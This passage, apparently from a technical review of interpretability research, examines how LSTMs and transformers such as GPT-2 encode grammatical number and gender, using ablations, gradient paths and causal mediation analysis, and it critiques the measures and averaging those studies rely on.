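The same procedure worked for grammatical gender. In "il bambino accanto alla madre è bello" ("the boy next to the mother is handsome"), the adjective must be masculine, like "bambino", despite the feminine noun in between. In the original Italian network, one unit, different from the number unit, strongly affected this choice. Across all 20 networks, neither gender acted as a default, and removing the three most important units lowered mean accuracy to 56% for masculine subjects with a feminine attractor and to 52% for the reverse.

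### The nested sentences

Lakretz and colleagues wrote four types of sentence to separate the effect of nesting from that of distance. In the "successive" types, the first verb comes before the second subject, while in the "nested" types both subjects come before both verbs. "Short" and "long" refer to the distance between the second subject and its verb. They generated 4,096 sentences of each type and later gave the same types to Italian speakers. The table shows the results for the second subject's verb when the two subjects differ in number.

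| Type | Example, translated | Prediction | Italian network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-Successive | the son says that the boy loves | good | almost no errors | few errors |
| Long-Successive | the son says that the friend next to the boy knows | good | almost no errors | few errors |
| Short-Nested | the son that the boy observes avoids | none | many errors, but better than chance | more errors than with matching subjects |
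| Long-Nested | the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | poor | worse than chance | better than chance (p = 0.028) |

As predicted, the network performed above chance on the outer verb in both types of nested sentence. The recordings of unit 815 also fit the account. In successive sentences, its activity fell to around zero after the first verb and rose again at the second subject. In nested sentences, it encoded the outer subject's number until the outer verb. The network's second most important number unit also tracked only the outer subject, but less reliably, and the third showed no clear long-range encoding of number.

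The account predicted only that the network would perform poorly on the inner verb, but worse-than-chance performance is also consistent with the mechanism. The recordings show the unit's output as well as its stored content, and that output stayed active across the inner verb, pushing the verb towards the number of the wrong subject. In "The boys that the farmer near the fathers watches know the daughters", the long-range record is plural because of "boys" and the short-range record is plural because of "fathers", so neither supports the singular "watches". In Short-Nested sentences, the short-range record is correct and competes with the long-range one, which would explain the intermediate error rate.

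The English network fits the account less well. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, tested it on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are". It fell below chance on the inner verb when that verb's subject, whether singular or plural, stood between two nouns of the opposite number, as the account predicts. But in Short-Nested sentences, it made more errors on the outer verb than on the inner one. Its error rate on the outer verb was above 20% in all four conditions, even when both subjects had the same number. If units 776 and 988 reliably preserved the outer subject's number, the outer verb should have been the easier of the two.

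Transformers also failed on the inner verb, which is a bigger problem for the argument. The four GPT-2 models in the 2022 experiment made almost no errors on this verb in Short-Nested sentences. Adding three words, such as "near the cabinet", pushed their accuracy below chance when the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. Two RoBERTa models, which use the words on both sides of the verb, fell below chance in the reverse condition too. Transformers have no memory cells that a first subject could occupy, and their attention can reach back to the inner subject directly, so failure on the inner verb is not specific to networks with one or two number units.

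Lakretz and colleagues ran their ablations only on sentences with a single dependency, so for nested sentences, the evidence that the occupied unit causes the errors comes from the recordings and the successful prediction. A more direct test would be to set unit 815 to the value for the inner subject's number just before the inner verb in a nested sentence and see whether the network then predicts the correct verb form.

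Another possible cause is that the networks rarely saw such sentences in training. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* by training six types of recurrent network on an artificial grammar, which let them vary sentence length and depth of nesting independently. All six types handled longer dependencies than those in their training data, but none systematically handled deeper nesting, even those with a built-in stack, a form of memory well suited to nested structures. The training data included sentences nested up to five levels deep, so a shortage of nested examples cannot be the whole explanation. The limit seems to depend on the depth of nesting in the training data, which suggests that handling only one long dependency at a time is a property of networks trained on ordinary text and not of LSTMs in general.

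### How people did on the same sentences

Lakretz and colleagues also used the network to predict how people would process these sentences. If the human brain relies on a similarly small mechanism, people should make more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, and the errors should increase when another noun separates the inner subject from its verb.

Sixty-one psychology students in Milan, all native speakers of Italian, each read 540 sentences, one word every half second, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. A third of the sentences were correct, a third had a verb in the wrong number, and a third were fillers, some with other kinds of mistakes. Failing to notice a wrong verb counted as an error. The main analysis used sentences with a plural attractor, because earlier experiments had found that plural attractors mislead people more than singular ones.

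As the first prediction stated, a mismatch between the two subjects increased errors more on the inner verb than on the outer one, in both Short-Nested (p = 0.02) and Long-Nested sentences (p = 0.008). The second prediction did not hold. People made somewhat more errors when the inner dependency was long, but the effect of mismatching subjects was not significantly larger in those sentences.

The clearest difference from the network is that people stayed just above chance on the inner verb of Long-Nested sentences. Lakretz and colleagues suggest the difference may be one of degree, with the network able to track one long dependency and people two but not three, though they didn't test sentences with three.

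The similarity between people's errors and the network's is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it looks. The network had to predict a verb, while the students judged one they had already seen, so the students' errors could arise at a different stage. Lakretz and colleagues also point out that an existing theory of human memory predicts more errors on inner verbs. In that theory, a reader who meets an unexpected verb searches memory for a matching subject and sometimes retrieves the wrong noun. The human results don't distinguish between this explanation and one based on a small set of number units.

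### Gender units in French

Sukumaran and colleagues repeated the single-unit ablations for gender in eight French LSTMs, all trained on Wikipedia. Three of them used the same word vectors for input and output. They tested two kinds of agreement:

| Agreement | No second noun | With an attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Noun and adjective | la robe est bleue (the dress is blue) | la robe avec le sac est bleue (the dress with the bag is blue) |
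| Noun and past participle | la robe est tombée (the dress fell) | la robe avec le sac est tombée (the dress with the bag fell) |

"Robe" is feminine and "sac" is masculine, so a network that matched gender to the most recent noun would predict "bleu" or "tombé". Other sentences have up to eleven words between the noun and the adjective or participle.

Sukumaran and colleagues found between one and five critical units per network, out of 1,300. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by over 40% in some constructions with an attractor of the other gender, and accuracy on the harder sentences fell to near chance. Sukumaran and colleagues highlighted every unit whose removal reduced accuracy by more than three standard deviations. If the effects of 1,300 ablations followed a normal distribution, one or two units would pass that threshold in each condition by chance. The size of the losses therefore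 matters more than the number of units, since chance would not produce a loss of 40%.

The same units mattered for adjectives and participles, which is evidence that the networks store gender in a form that works for both kinds of agreement. But the two constructions are very similar, since both words follow a form of "être" ("to be"), agree with the subject and usually mark the feminine with an added "-e". A harder test would be the participle in "les offres que le directeur a acceptées", which agrees with an object and follows a different auxiliary.

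In the French network that Sukumaran and colleagues describe most fully, unit 1098 affected gender agreement after both singular and plural nouns, while unit 870 affected it only after plural ones. Unit 958 affected agreement when there was an attractor or a long gap, whatever the gender, so they call it a syntax unit. The evidence for this is more direct than the evidence for unit 1150 in the English network, but they list no such unit for most of the other French networks.

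Ablation hurt feminine agreement far more than masculine agreement. Sukumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that masculine is the default and that the networks therefore need an explicit signal only for feminine nouns. The Italian networks had a default for number but not for gender. The two experiments used different languages, test sentences and methods of removing units, and neither shows which of these differences explains the discrepancy.

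### A check with gradients

All of these units were found by zero ablation. Only the English pair, 776 and 988, has also been confirmed by the gradient-based influence paths of Lu and colleagues. A gradient measures how much the output changes when an activation changes slightly.

The method starts from the input vectors for "boy" and "boys" and treats the point halfway between them as a noun without number. Let w be the vector for "boy", w⁰ the halfway point, and q the score of "greets" minus the score of "greet". Lu and colleagues move from w⁰ to w in small steps, calculate the gradient of q at each step and average the results. Multiplying this average by the distance moved gives the total effect of the noun's number:

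(w − w⁰) · average gradient = q(w) − q(w⁰)

By the chain rule, the gradient is a sum over all routes through the network, and each route contributes the product of the derivatives along it. These contributions therefore add up exactly to the total effect. If q were 1 at the halfway point and 4 at "boy", they would add up to 3.

In every type of sentence, the same route carried the largest share of the influence towards the correct verb. It enters the second layer's cells at the subject and stays there until the verb. Of the nearly 7,000 routes in nounPP sentences, this one carried 10% of this influence for singular subjects and 5% for plural ones. To rank individual units, Lu and colleagues split the route into 650 parts, one for each cell in the second layer, and units 776 and 988 ranked highest.

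The check supports the choice of units better than it supports the idea that they account for nearly all of the network's accuracy. Lu and colleagues also kept only the main route from the subject and set everything else to its average. Accuracy fell from 87% to 70% in nounPP sentences, and from 96% to 69% when an adverb preceded the verb. Some of this loss may arise because fixed gates cannot respond to individual words. Like the learned masks of De Cao and colleagues, the method has confirmed the two units only in the one English network.

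### Which parts of the account recur

The most widely replicated finding is that an LSTM uses very few cells to carry a grammatical feature over a distance. It holds for number in English and Italian and for gender in Italian and French. In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues had already reported that their key findings recurred in English networks with different starting weights and settings. Both original networks also had ten short-range number units each.

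The networks differ in how their units store grammatical number. The English network has one unit for singular and one for plural, the original Italian network has one unit for both, and some of the other Italian networks have a unit that stores only plural subjects.

The gate control is much less well established. Researchers have traced connections from a syntax unit to the number units only in the English network. Lakretz and colleagues didn't look for syntax units in Italian because they lacked the resources to do so. They argue that similar units must exist, since something has to control when the number unit stores and releases a number. In the four Italian networks whose gates they plotted, the gates opened and closed at the right words, but this doesn't show which units control them.

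The Italian and French networks are also the same size as the English one, with two layers of 650 cells, and all of them were trained on Wikipedia. The repetitions therefore provide little evidence about larger LSTMs or other kinds of training text. Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the LSTM architecture favours single-cell storage. An LSTM's gates act on each cell separately, so the easiest way to protect a simple feature like number is to keep it in one cell. Transformers have no such gates, so if this explanation is right, there is less reason to expect them to store number in a single unit.

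## Causal mediation analysis: Vig and colleagues, 2020

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, looking for the parts of the model that lead it to continue "The nurse said that" with "she" more often than with "he". They used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of the effect of a changed input passes through a given component. Finlayson and colleagues later used the same method for subject-verb agreement. For research on syntax, the method matters more than the findings about gender. Vig and colleagues warn in the shorter conference version, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, that their conclusions may not hold for other linguistic phenomena.

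### Direct and indirect effects

The framework comes from Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), who illustrates it with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may have its own effect on the disease. The drug can therefore influence recovery directly or through aspirin. Aspirin is a mediator, a variable that lies on one of the routes from cause to outcome. Pearl separates the routes with three comparisons, each against the same patient without the drug:

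- **Total effect (TE).** The patient gets the drug and takes as much aspirin as the headaches prompt.
- **Natural direct effect (NDE).** The patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as without it.
- **Natural indirect effect (NIE).** The patient doesn't get the drug but takes as much aspirin as with it.

A clinical trial can estimate the average total effect by comparing two groups. The other two effects are harder to estimate, because that requires knowing how much aspirin the same patient would take both with and without the drug. Pearl shows that researchers can estimate their averages under extra assumptions, roughly that no unmeasured factor influences both aspirin use and recovery.

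With a trained language model, researchers don't need such assumptions, because they can run the same sentence both with and without a change.

A NeurIPS reviewer objected in 2020 that the conference version did not state the assumptions behind mediation analysis, and that residual connections, which carry information around a component, might violate them. This objection does little to undermine the measurements, because the experimenter sets the mediator's value directly instead of inferring its effect from observed data. Residual connections do complicate the interpretation, since a component's effect can depend on the information they carry.

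### The nurse example

Vig and colleagues measure bias by the ratio

y = p(anti-stereotypical pronoun) / p(stereotypical pronoun)

A value below 1 means that the model favours the stereotype. After "The nurse said that", their example model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y is about 0.14. They then replace "nurse" with "man". After "The man said that", "he" gets 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, so y is about 13.1. The total effect is the relative change:

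TE = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

The result is 93.8 if the two ratios are not rounded first. An effect of 0 would mean that changing the word left the ratio the same.

For the other two effects, let z be a neuron, and let y(nurse, z from man) be the ratio when the model reads the "nurse" prompt but z has its value from the "man" prompt. Then:

NDE = y(man, z from nurse) / y(nurse) − 1

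NIE = y(nurse, z from man) / y(nurse) − 1

Suppose that copying one neuron's value into the "nurse" run raises y from 0.14 to 0.154. The neuron's NIE is then 0.154 / 0.14 − 1 = 0.1. If holding the same neuron at its "nurse" value in the "man" run gives y = 12.6, the NDE is 12.6 / 0.14 − 1 = 89. The two effects don't add up to the total effect in this example, and they don't have to in general. Vig and colleagues average each effect over all prompts.

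The NIE is the effect of a counterfactual replacement, so its meaning depends on how the two inputs differ. "Nurse" and "man" differ in more than gender, since only "nurse" names a profession, and a neuron that carries any such difference could shift the pronoun. An agreement experiment would use a pair like "boy" and "boys", which comes much closer to differing only in number.

### Neurons at the profession word

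For the neuron experiment, Vig and colleagues combined 17 templates, such as "The ___ said that" and "The ___ cried because", with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. They used only professions that GPT-2 processes as a single unit of text. They replaced stereotypically female professions with "man" and stereotypically male ones with "woman". To check the templates, they inserted "woman" and "man" into each. "Woman" made "she" 2.5 to 45 times as probable as "he", and "man" made "he" 3 to 55 times as probable as "she".

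Vig and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 and a smaller distilled version. They treated each coordinate of a layer's output as a neuron and changed it only at the profession word. Layer 0 is the word embedding, the vector the model looks up for a word before any other computation. The total effect averaged 112.3 in GPT-2 small and 225.2 in GPT-2 XL, but only 0.12 in a GPT-2 small with random weights, so the effect depends on training.

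Vig and colleagues ranked the neurons of GPT-2 small by their individual NIE and then replaced growing sets of them, starting from the top. Replacing about 4% of the neurons, or roughly 400, was enough to match the effect of replacing all of them. Many of the remaining neurons reduced the effect when added. Of the top 4%, 57% were in layers 0 and 1, which hold about 15% of all neurons.

Much of this result follows from the set-up, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the model handles gender in its earliest layers. The word enters the model only through its embedding. If an experimenter replaces all 768 coordinates of the embedding of "nurse" with those of "man", the model computes exactly what it would compute for "The man said that". The effect then equals the total effect, however the model processes gender. Replacing some of the coordinates partly changes the word. Large effects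 in layer 0 therefore show mainly that the pronoun depends on the profession, which the total effect had already established. Effects in layer 1 are only slightly more informative, because only one attention layer has passed information from the original embedding to the later words.

The set-up also limits what the experiment could find in late layers, because a change to the final layer's output at "nurse" can no longer reach the pronoun. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that later studies, using other methods, have mostly found bias-related attention heads and neurons in the final layers, though in some models the neurons were in both early and late layers. An experiment at the profession word would miss neurons that act only at the end of the prompt, so these findings don't contradict the 2020 result.

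After falling sharply beyond layer 1, the effects rose slightly in the middle layers of every trained GPT-2 model, but not in the random one. The rise is a weaker pattern, but it is more informative about location. Five models outside the GPT-2 family did not show the same sharp drop after the embedding, and in one of them, Transformer-XL, the effects increased over the first third of the layers.

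The replacement word matters too. When Vig and colleagues replaced the professions with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effects were spread across the layers. In GPT-2 small, only about 30 of the 100 strongest neurons were in layers 0 and 1. They take this as evidence that the embeddings contain little information about gender-neutral reference. Another difficulty is that the model may read "they" as a plural that refers to someone else, as in "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes".

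Neurons in different layers are also not fully separate mediators. Vig and colleagues noticed that a coordinate with a strong effect in one layer often had a similar effect in the next. Residual connections can explain this. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so coordinate 300 at layer 5 includes the value of coordinate 300 at layer 4. A tally of influential neurons may therefore count the same information several times.

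### Why single effects don't add up to the joint effect

Vig and colleagues also added up the effects of all the individual neurons and compared the sum with the effect of replacing all neurons at once:

| | Distilled | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of single-neuron effects | 6.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Joint effect | 130.9 | 112.3 | 116.0 | 96.9 | 225.2 |

Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons work synergistically, each amplifying the effects of others. But the ratio scale alone can produce a gap this large between the sum of the individual effects and the joint effect. If two neurons each multiply the ratio by 10, each has an effect of 9 and the sum is 18, while together they multiply it by 100, for an effect of 99. The gap can be wider when many neurons each have a tiny effect. Suppose that each of 10,000 neurons multiplies the ratio by 1.000473,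 regardless of what the others do. Their individual effects add up to 4.7 and their joint effect is about 112, close to the 4.0 and 112.3 for GPT-2 small. Averaging over prompts makes the comparison rough, but the table alone doesn't show that the neurons depend on one another beyond this multiplication.

Ranking neurons one by one fails when a neuron's factor depends on which other neurons the experimenter has replaced. If the factors did not depend on each other in this way, the neurons with the largest individual factors would also have the largest joint effect, and only the sum of their individual effects would be misleading.

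There are good reasons to expect such dependence in a transformer. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) points out that attention multiplies activations together, and gives a simple example. If two activations both equal 3, their product is 9. Raising either one to 4 adds 3 to the product, but raising both to 4 adds 7.

Backup components are another source of dependence, because they contribute much more once other components are disabled. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences where one person gives something to another. One attention head's effect on the score difference between the names rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after they disabled the heads that normally do this job, so a ranking based on single replacements would have placed that head far too low.

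For neurons, the clearest evidence comes from Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, who returned to the profession prompts. Their neurons are coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs, so they are not quite the same mediators as in 2020. They compared sets chosen by individual ranking with sets chosen jointly by gradient descent, which adjusts the whole selection to maximise its combined effect. The results for GPT-2 small were:

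| Largest share of neurons replaced | Ranked one by one | Chosen jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 30 | 48 |
| 5% | 85 | 146 |
| 10% | 127 | 1,320 |
| 15% | 141 | 8,655 |

The ranking did fairly well for small sets, but at 15%, the jointly chosen set had about 60 times the effect of the ranked one. That gap would be very hard to explain if each neuron contributed a fixed factor. In GPT-2 medium, joint selection favoured the first layer, while individual ranking relied more on later layers.

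The jointly chosen sets may not be the neurons that the model normally uses, though. Changing the word itself had an average effect of only 112.3 in the 2020 experiment, so an intervention with an effect of 8,655 shifted the pronouns far more than changing "nurse" to "man" would. Yan and colleagues report that roughly half of the components push the ratio up and half push it down. Replacing only those that push it up creates a combination of activations that neither prompt produces. The ratio also has no upper limit, and in GPT-2 medium the search reached 68 million.

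The joint effect of several neurons doesn't always exceed the sum of their individual effects. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested small groups of neurons in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, on questions that require combining facts. On average, a group's joint effect was about 80% of the sum of its members' individual effects, and strong interactions between pairs were rare. The error from relying on single-neuron scores therefore depends on the task, the measure and the size of the group. Another NeurIPS reviewer noted that testing joint effects directly takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 small has nearly 50 million pairs of neurons even at a single word position.

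### Attention heads and when the effects add up

Vig and colleagues ran a separate experiment on attention heads, with prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, which is the stereotypical reading, while "was screaming" suggests that "she" is the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and used each head's attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence as the mediator.

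In GPT-2 small, replacing the attention of just 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of replacing the attention of all of them. The first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5, whereas the neurons with the strongest effects were in layers 0 and 1. Since the mediator in this experiment is the attention from the pronoun, the result concerns how the model links the pronoun to an earlier noun, not where it first processes the noun's gender associations.

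For heads, the sum of the individual effects differed from the joint effect by at most 11.3%. Vig and colleagues infer that the heads work largely independently. The scale also contributes to this close match, because small multiplicative effects nearly add. Two heads that each raise the ratio by 10% raise it by 21% together, rather than 20%. The total effect on these prompts was 0.25 in GPT-2 small and about 1 in GPT-2 XL, far below the effects in the neuron experiment.

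The direct and indirect effects also added up approximately to the total effect, TE ≈ NDE + NIE. Nothing guarantees this in a nonlinear model. It holds exactly if, for every prompt,

y(he) − y(he, z from she) = y(she, z from he) − y(she)

In words, switching the head's attention from its "she" pattern to its "he" pattern must change the ratio by the same amount whichever pronoun the prompt contains. Pearl describes a patient for whom the corresponding condition fails. The patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, the direct and indirect effects are both zero, yet the treated patient recovers, because the whole effect comes from the interaction between the drug and aspirin.

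Vig and colleagues compared the two sides of the equation for every head and prompt. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0, and it explained 78% of the variance. Vaidvanathan and colleagues offer an explanation. They prove that the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how much the new input changes the component, how much it changes the information that bypasses the component, and how strongly the rest of the network curves between the two states. Swapping one pronoun changes the activations little, so the interaction stays small.

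Even so, the two measures can rank the heads differently. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs in GPT-2 small and found a rank correlation of only 0.60 between the measures on gender bias. One likely reason is that most heads have effects close to zero, so small deviations can change their order. For subject-verb agreement, where the two inputs differ only in the number of one word, the correlation was 0.996. This is reassuring for agreement studies, although the result is for heads, not neurons.

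The names of these measures vary between papers. The right-hand side is Vig and colleagues' NIE before division by the baseline. Vaidvanathan and colleagues and *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) call it the "pure indirect effect" and use "natural indirect effect" for the left-hand side.

### How one prompt can dominate the average

Pearl mostly measures effects as differences. Vig and colleagues instead divide by the original ratio because it varies so much between prompts, but this causes a problem when they average the results. Within a template, replacing any stereotypically female profession with "man" produces the same sentence, and so the same ratio. The total effects for these professions therefore differ only because of the original ratio in the denominator, and a smaller original ratio gives a larger effect.

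Take the ratio of 13.1 for "The man said that" and two prompts with invented probabilities:

| Prompt | "he" | "she" | Original ratio | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher said that | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 25 |
| The maid said that | 0.2% | 40% | 0.005 | 2,619 |

The average is 1,322, and the second prompt contributes 99% of it. If the model gave "he" a probability of 0.1% after "The maid said that", instead of 0.2%, the average would double to 2,632. Averaging logarithms is much less sensitive. The geometric mean of the factors by which the ratio grows would rise only from 262 to 371.

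The same problem can distort a ranking of neurons. Suppose neuron A triples the ratio in both prompts, while neuron B multiplies it by 6 in one and has no effect in the other. A's effect is 2 in both prompts, so its average is 2. B's effects are 5 and 0, which average 2.5, so B ranks higher even though it has an effect in only one prompt. The geometric mean of the multipliers is 3 for A and about 2.4 for B, which ranks A higher.

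The real prompts vary enough for this to matter. In the distilled model, the probability of "he" after "The ___ said that" ranged from 1.1% to 31.8% across professions. For GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues also report an average total effect of 129.4 for stereotypically female professions, 15.2 for stereotypically male ones and 112.3 overall. The overall average is consistent with the other two only if about 85% of the prompts belong to the group labelled female, but their list has 26 female professions and 121 male ones, not counting words like "actress" that are female by definition. The labels may be reversed or may refer to the inserted word, so it is unclear which group has the larger effects.

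Vig and colleagues repeated parts of their analysis with three other measures. The simplest is the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" after rescaling them to add up to 1. In the nurse example, this difference goes from −0.76 to 0.86, a change of 1.62. The change can't exceed 2, so no single prompt can dominate the average. The other two measures are statistical distances between the pronoun probabilities before and after the intervention. With the three measures, effects were less concentrated in a few components, but their relative distribution across layers and heads stayed broadly the same, and larger models still tended to show larger effects on the pronoun prompts.

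These checks make it unlikely that a few extreme ratios created the pattern across layers, but they don't show whether neurons work synergistically. That conclusion depends on the scale on which the individual effects are added. A fairer test would compare the sum of the individual changes in the logarithm of the ratio with the joint change, because independent factors add up exactly on a log scale.

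## Mediation analysis of agreement in GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet

In 2021, Finlayson and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to look for the neurons responsible for subject-verb agreement. As in the gender experiments, a neuron is one coordinate of a layer's output. They concluded that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active only when the verb directly follows its subject. Much of the evidence for this claim may instead reflect the word position at which they changed the neurons.

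### Six structures and a swapped subject

Finlayson and colleagues took the templates of Lakretz and colleagues, enlarged the vocabulary and added relative clauses. This gave six structures:

| Structure | Example | Words between subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | the athlete confuses | 0 |
| Within a relative clause | the friend (that) the lawyers like | 0 |
| Across one adverb | the kids gently admire | 1 |
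| Across two adverbs | the father openly and deliberately avoids | 3 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | the mother behind the cars approves | 3 |
| Across a relative clause | the farmer (that) the parents love confuses | 3 or 4 |

In the second structure, the verb to predict is "like", its subject is "lawyers", and the attractor "friend" comes before the subject. For each structure, they drew 300 prompts at random from all combinations of nouns and verbs. They tested five sizes of GPT-2 and two other transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet. Transformer-XL also processes text from left to right but can use a much longer context. XLNet learns by predicting the words of a text in many different orders.

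The intervention on the input, which they call swap-number, replaces the subject with its other form, such as "author" with "authors", and leaves everything else alone. To calculate its total effect, take one verb and the two versions of a prompt. Let y(sg) be the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one when the subject is singular, and y(pl) the same ratio when the subject is plural:

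y(sg) = p(confuse | the author) / p(confuses | the author)

y(pl) = p(confuses | the authors) / p(confuse | the authors)

Both are below 1 if the model gets both versions right. The total effect follows a single ratio, "confuse" over "confuses", from one version to the other. It starts at y(sg). After the swap, "confuse" is the right form, so the ratio becomes 1 / y(pl). The relative change is therefore

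TE = (1 / y(pl)) / y(sg) − 1 = 1 / (y(sg) · y(pl)) − 1

Suppose y(sg) is 0.02 and y(pl) is 0.01. The swap raises the ratio from 0.02 to 1/0.01 = 100, a factor of 5,000, so the total effect is 4,999. Starting from the plural version gives the same result because the formula is symmetric in y(sg) and y(pl).

Because the ratios are multiplied, the total effect is very sensitive to changes in them. If the wrong form became half as probable relative to the right one in both versions, the total effect would rise from 4,999 to 19,999. The total effect can also be large when the model makes an error. If y(sg) were 2, the model would prefer the wrong verb after a singular subject, but with a y(pl) of 0.0001 the total effect would still be 4,999.

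### How strongly GPT-2 prefers the right verb

In the two structures where the verb directly follows the subject, the average total effect was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on model size. The largest average that Vig and colleagues found for gender bias was about 225. Finlayson and colleagues had expected this difference, since training directly rewards predicting the correct verb form. In models with random weights, the total effect was always close to zero.

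Adverbs raised the total effect further, most of all in the two smallest models. Finlayson and colleagues suspect that an adverb signals that a verb is coming, which makes both forms more probable but helps the correct one more. They support this by showing that adverbs increased the probability of both forms by similar factors, which gives the form that was already more probable a larger absolute gain. But the total effect depends only on ratios, so it stays the same if an adverb makes both forms four times as probable. It rises only if the correct form gains by a larger factor, at least in the prompts that dominate the average, and the signal of a coming verb doesn't explain why that would happen.

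Nouns between the subject and verb lowered the total effect. The drop depends on which words intervene rather than how many, since "behind the cars" and "openly and deliberately" are both three words long. Whether the attractor was singular or plural made little difference across a prepositional phrase, but across a relative clause the total effect was larger with a singular attractor. Omitting "that" from the relative clause lowered the total effect only slightly.

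Larger models did not have larger total effects. Finlayson and colleagues had predicted that larger models would prefer the correct form by a wider margin, since they choose it more often. GPT-2 Medium, the second-smallest standard size, had the largest effects in most structures with an attractor. The differences between sizes call for some caution because a few prompts with very small ratios can dominate this kind of average, as in the gender experiments. Transformer-XL had much smaller total effects than GPT-2 in every structure. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that it may spread probability over more words, which could shrink the ratios without changing which form it prefers.

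### The advantage of plural subjects

The total effect can't show whether a model handles singular or plural subjects better, so Finlayson and colleagues also examined the two ratios separately. They define the grammaticality margin as 1 / y, the probability of the right form divided by that of the wrong one. In the example above, it is 50 for the singular subject and 100 for the plural one.

In GPT-2 Medium, the margin was higher for plural subjects than for singular ones in every structure, whatever the number of the attractor. For a given subject, the margin was also higher when the attractor had the same number. A plural noun before the subject, as in "the friends that the lawyer likes", had the largest effect. It greatly reduced the margin for singular subjects and greatly increased it for plural ones.

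Finlayson and colleagues suggest that plural verbs may be the default in GPT-2, since English adds "-s" to third-person singular verbs but not to plural ones. They cite Jumelet and colleagues for the same finding in an LSTM, though that network also had a bias towards the singular.

A higher margin for plural subjects doesn't require a plural default. In the earlier example with margins of 50 and 100, the ratio of the plural to the singular verb is 0.02 after a singular subject and 100 after a plural one. A model could produce these margins in different ways. It might start from a ratio of about 1.4 when it has no information about number, and each kind of subject might then shift the ratio by a factor of about 71 in its own direction. Or it might start from 0.02, a singular default, and multiply the ratio by 5,000 when it detects a plural subject.

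Interventions can distinguish the two arrangements. Removing the information about number leaves the first model near 1.4 and the second near 0.02. Solinsky and Pakhomov ran a similar test in 2026, using learned features instead of neurons. When they removed the "plural" features from plural subjects in Pythia-70M, the model produced singular verbs. The singular features had less influence on the verb. They found similar results in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the models mark plural and leave singular unmarked. This supports the second arrangement, but none of these models is GPT-2, where the plural advantage was found. That advantage may also be partly due to frequency, because forms like "admire" are also infinitives.

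### Two patterns across the layers

Finlayson and colleagues measured the natural indirect effect of one neuron at a time, then averaged the top 5% of effects in each layer. Including all neurons lowered the averages but left the shape of the curve across layers the same.

In GPT-2, the shape depended on whether anything stood between subject and verb:

- **Nothing in between.** The effects kept growing from layer to layer and were largest at the end of the model.
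- **One or more words in between.** The effects peaked at layer 0, peaked again in the upper-middle layers, and then dropped sharply to zero in the last ones.

A single adverb was enough to produce the second pattern. Finlayson and colleagues therefore argue that the model uses a separate mechanism whenever anything separates the subject from the verb, and they compare this division to the long-range and short-range units of Lakretz and colleagues. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns, but XLNet showed only one, in which the effects approached zero in the final layer for every structure.

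The peak at layer 0 is no more informative than in the gender experiments. Layer 0 again appears to be the word embedding, since DistilGPT-2 has six layers but its results run from layer 0 to layer 6. The upper-middle peak is more interesting and agrees with earlier probing studies that found the most syntactic information in those layers.

As a control, Finlayson and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The effects were very small even at their peak in layer 0 and stayed near zero in the layers above, so the sizeable effects in the trained model result from training. The difference between the two patterns could still come from the architecture, because an architectural limit on where a change can have an effect applies to trained and untrained models alike.

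In larger models, the peak effects were smaller and spread over more layers. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that larger models distribute agreement over more neurons. Wider layers may explain part of the decrease. GPT-2 XL has 1,600 coordinates per layer and GPT-2 Small has 768, so if the same total influence is spread over a layer in the same proportions, each coordinate in the larger model has about half as much.

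### Which neurons the structures share

Finlayson and colleagues also checked whether the same neurons matter in different structures. For each pair of structures, they took the top 5% of neurons in a layer for each structure and calculated the share that appears in both sets. Two random selections would have about 5% in common.

They then compared these overlaps with a similarity matrix that they had built by hand from seven features, such as whether a sentence contains a relative clause, whether it contains an adverb, and how many words separate subject and verb. The more features two structures share, the more similar they count. For each model, they report the layer whose overlaps came closest to the matrix, measured by the sum of the absolute differences over all pairs:

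| Model | Best-matching layer | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 21 of 24 | 443 |
| XLNet | 8 of 12 | 486 |
| Transformer-XL | 15 of 18 | 510 |

In GPT-2 Medium, linguistically similar structures tended to share more of their important neurons. Transformer-XL did not always follow this pattern. For example, sentences with a singular relative clause shared more neurons with prepositional-phrase sentences than with sentences containing a plural relative clause, so the attractor's number seems to have mattered more than the kind of phrase it was in.

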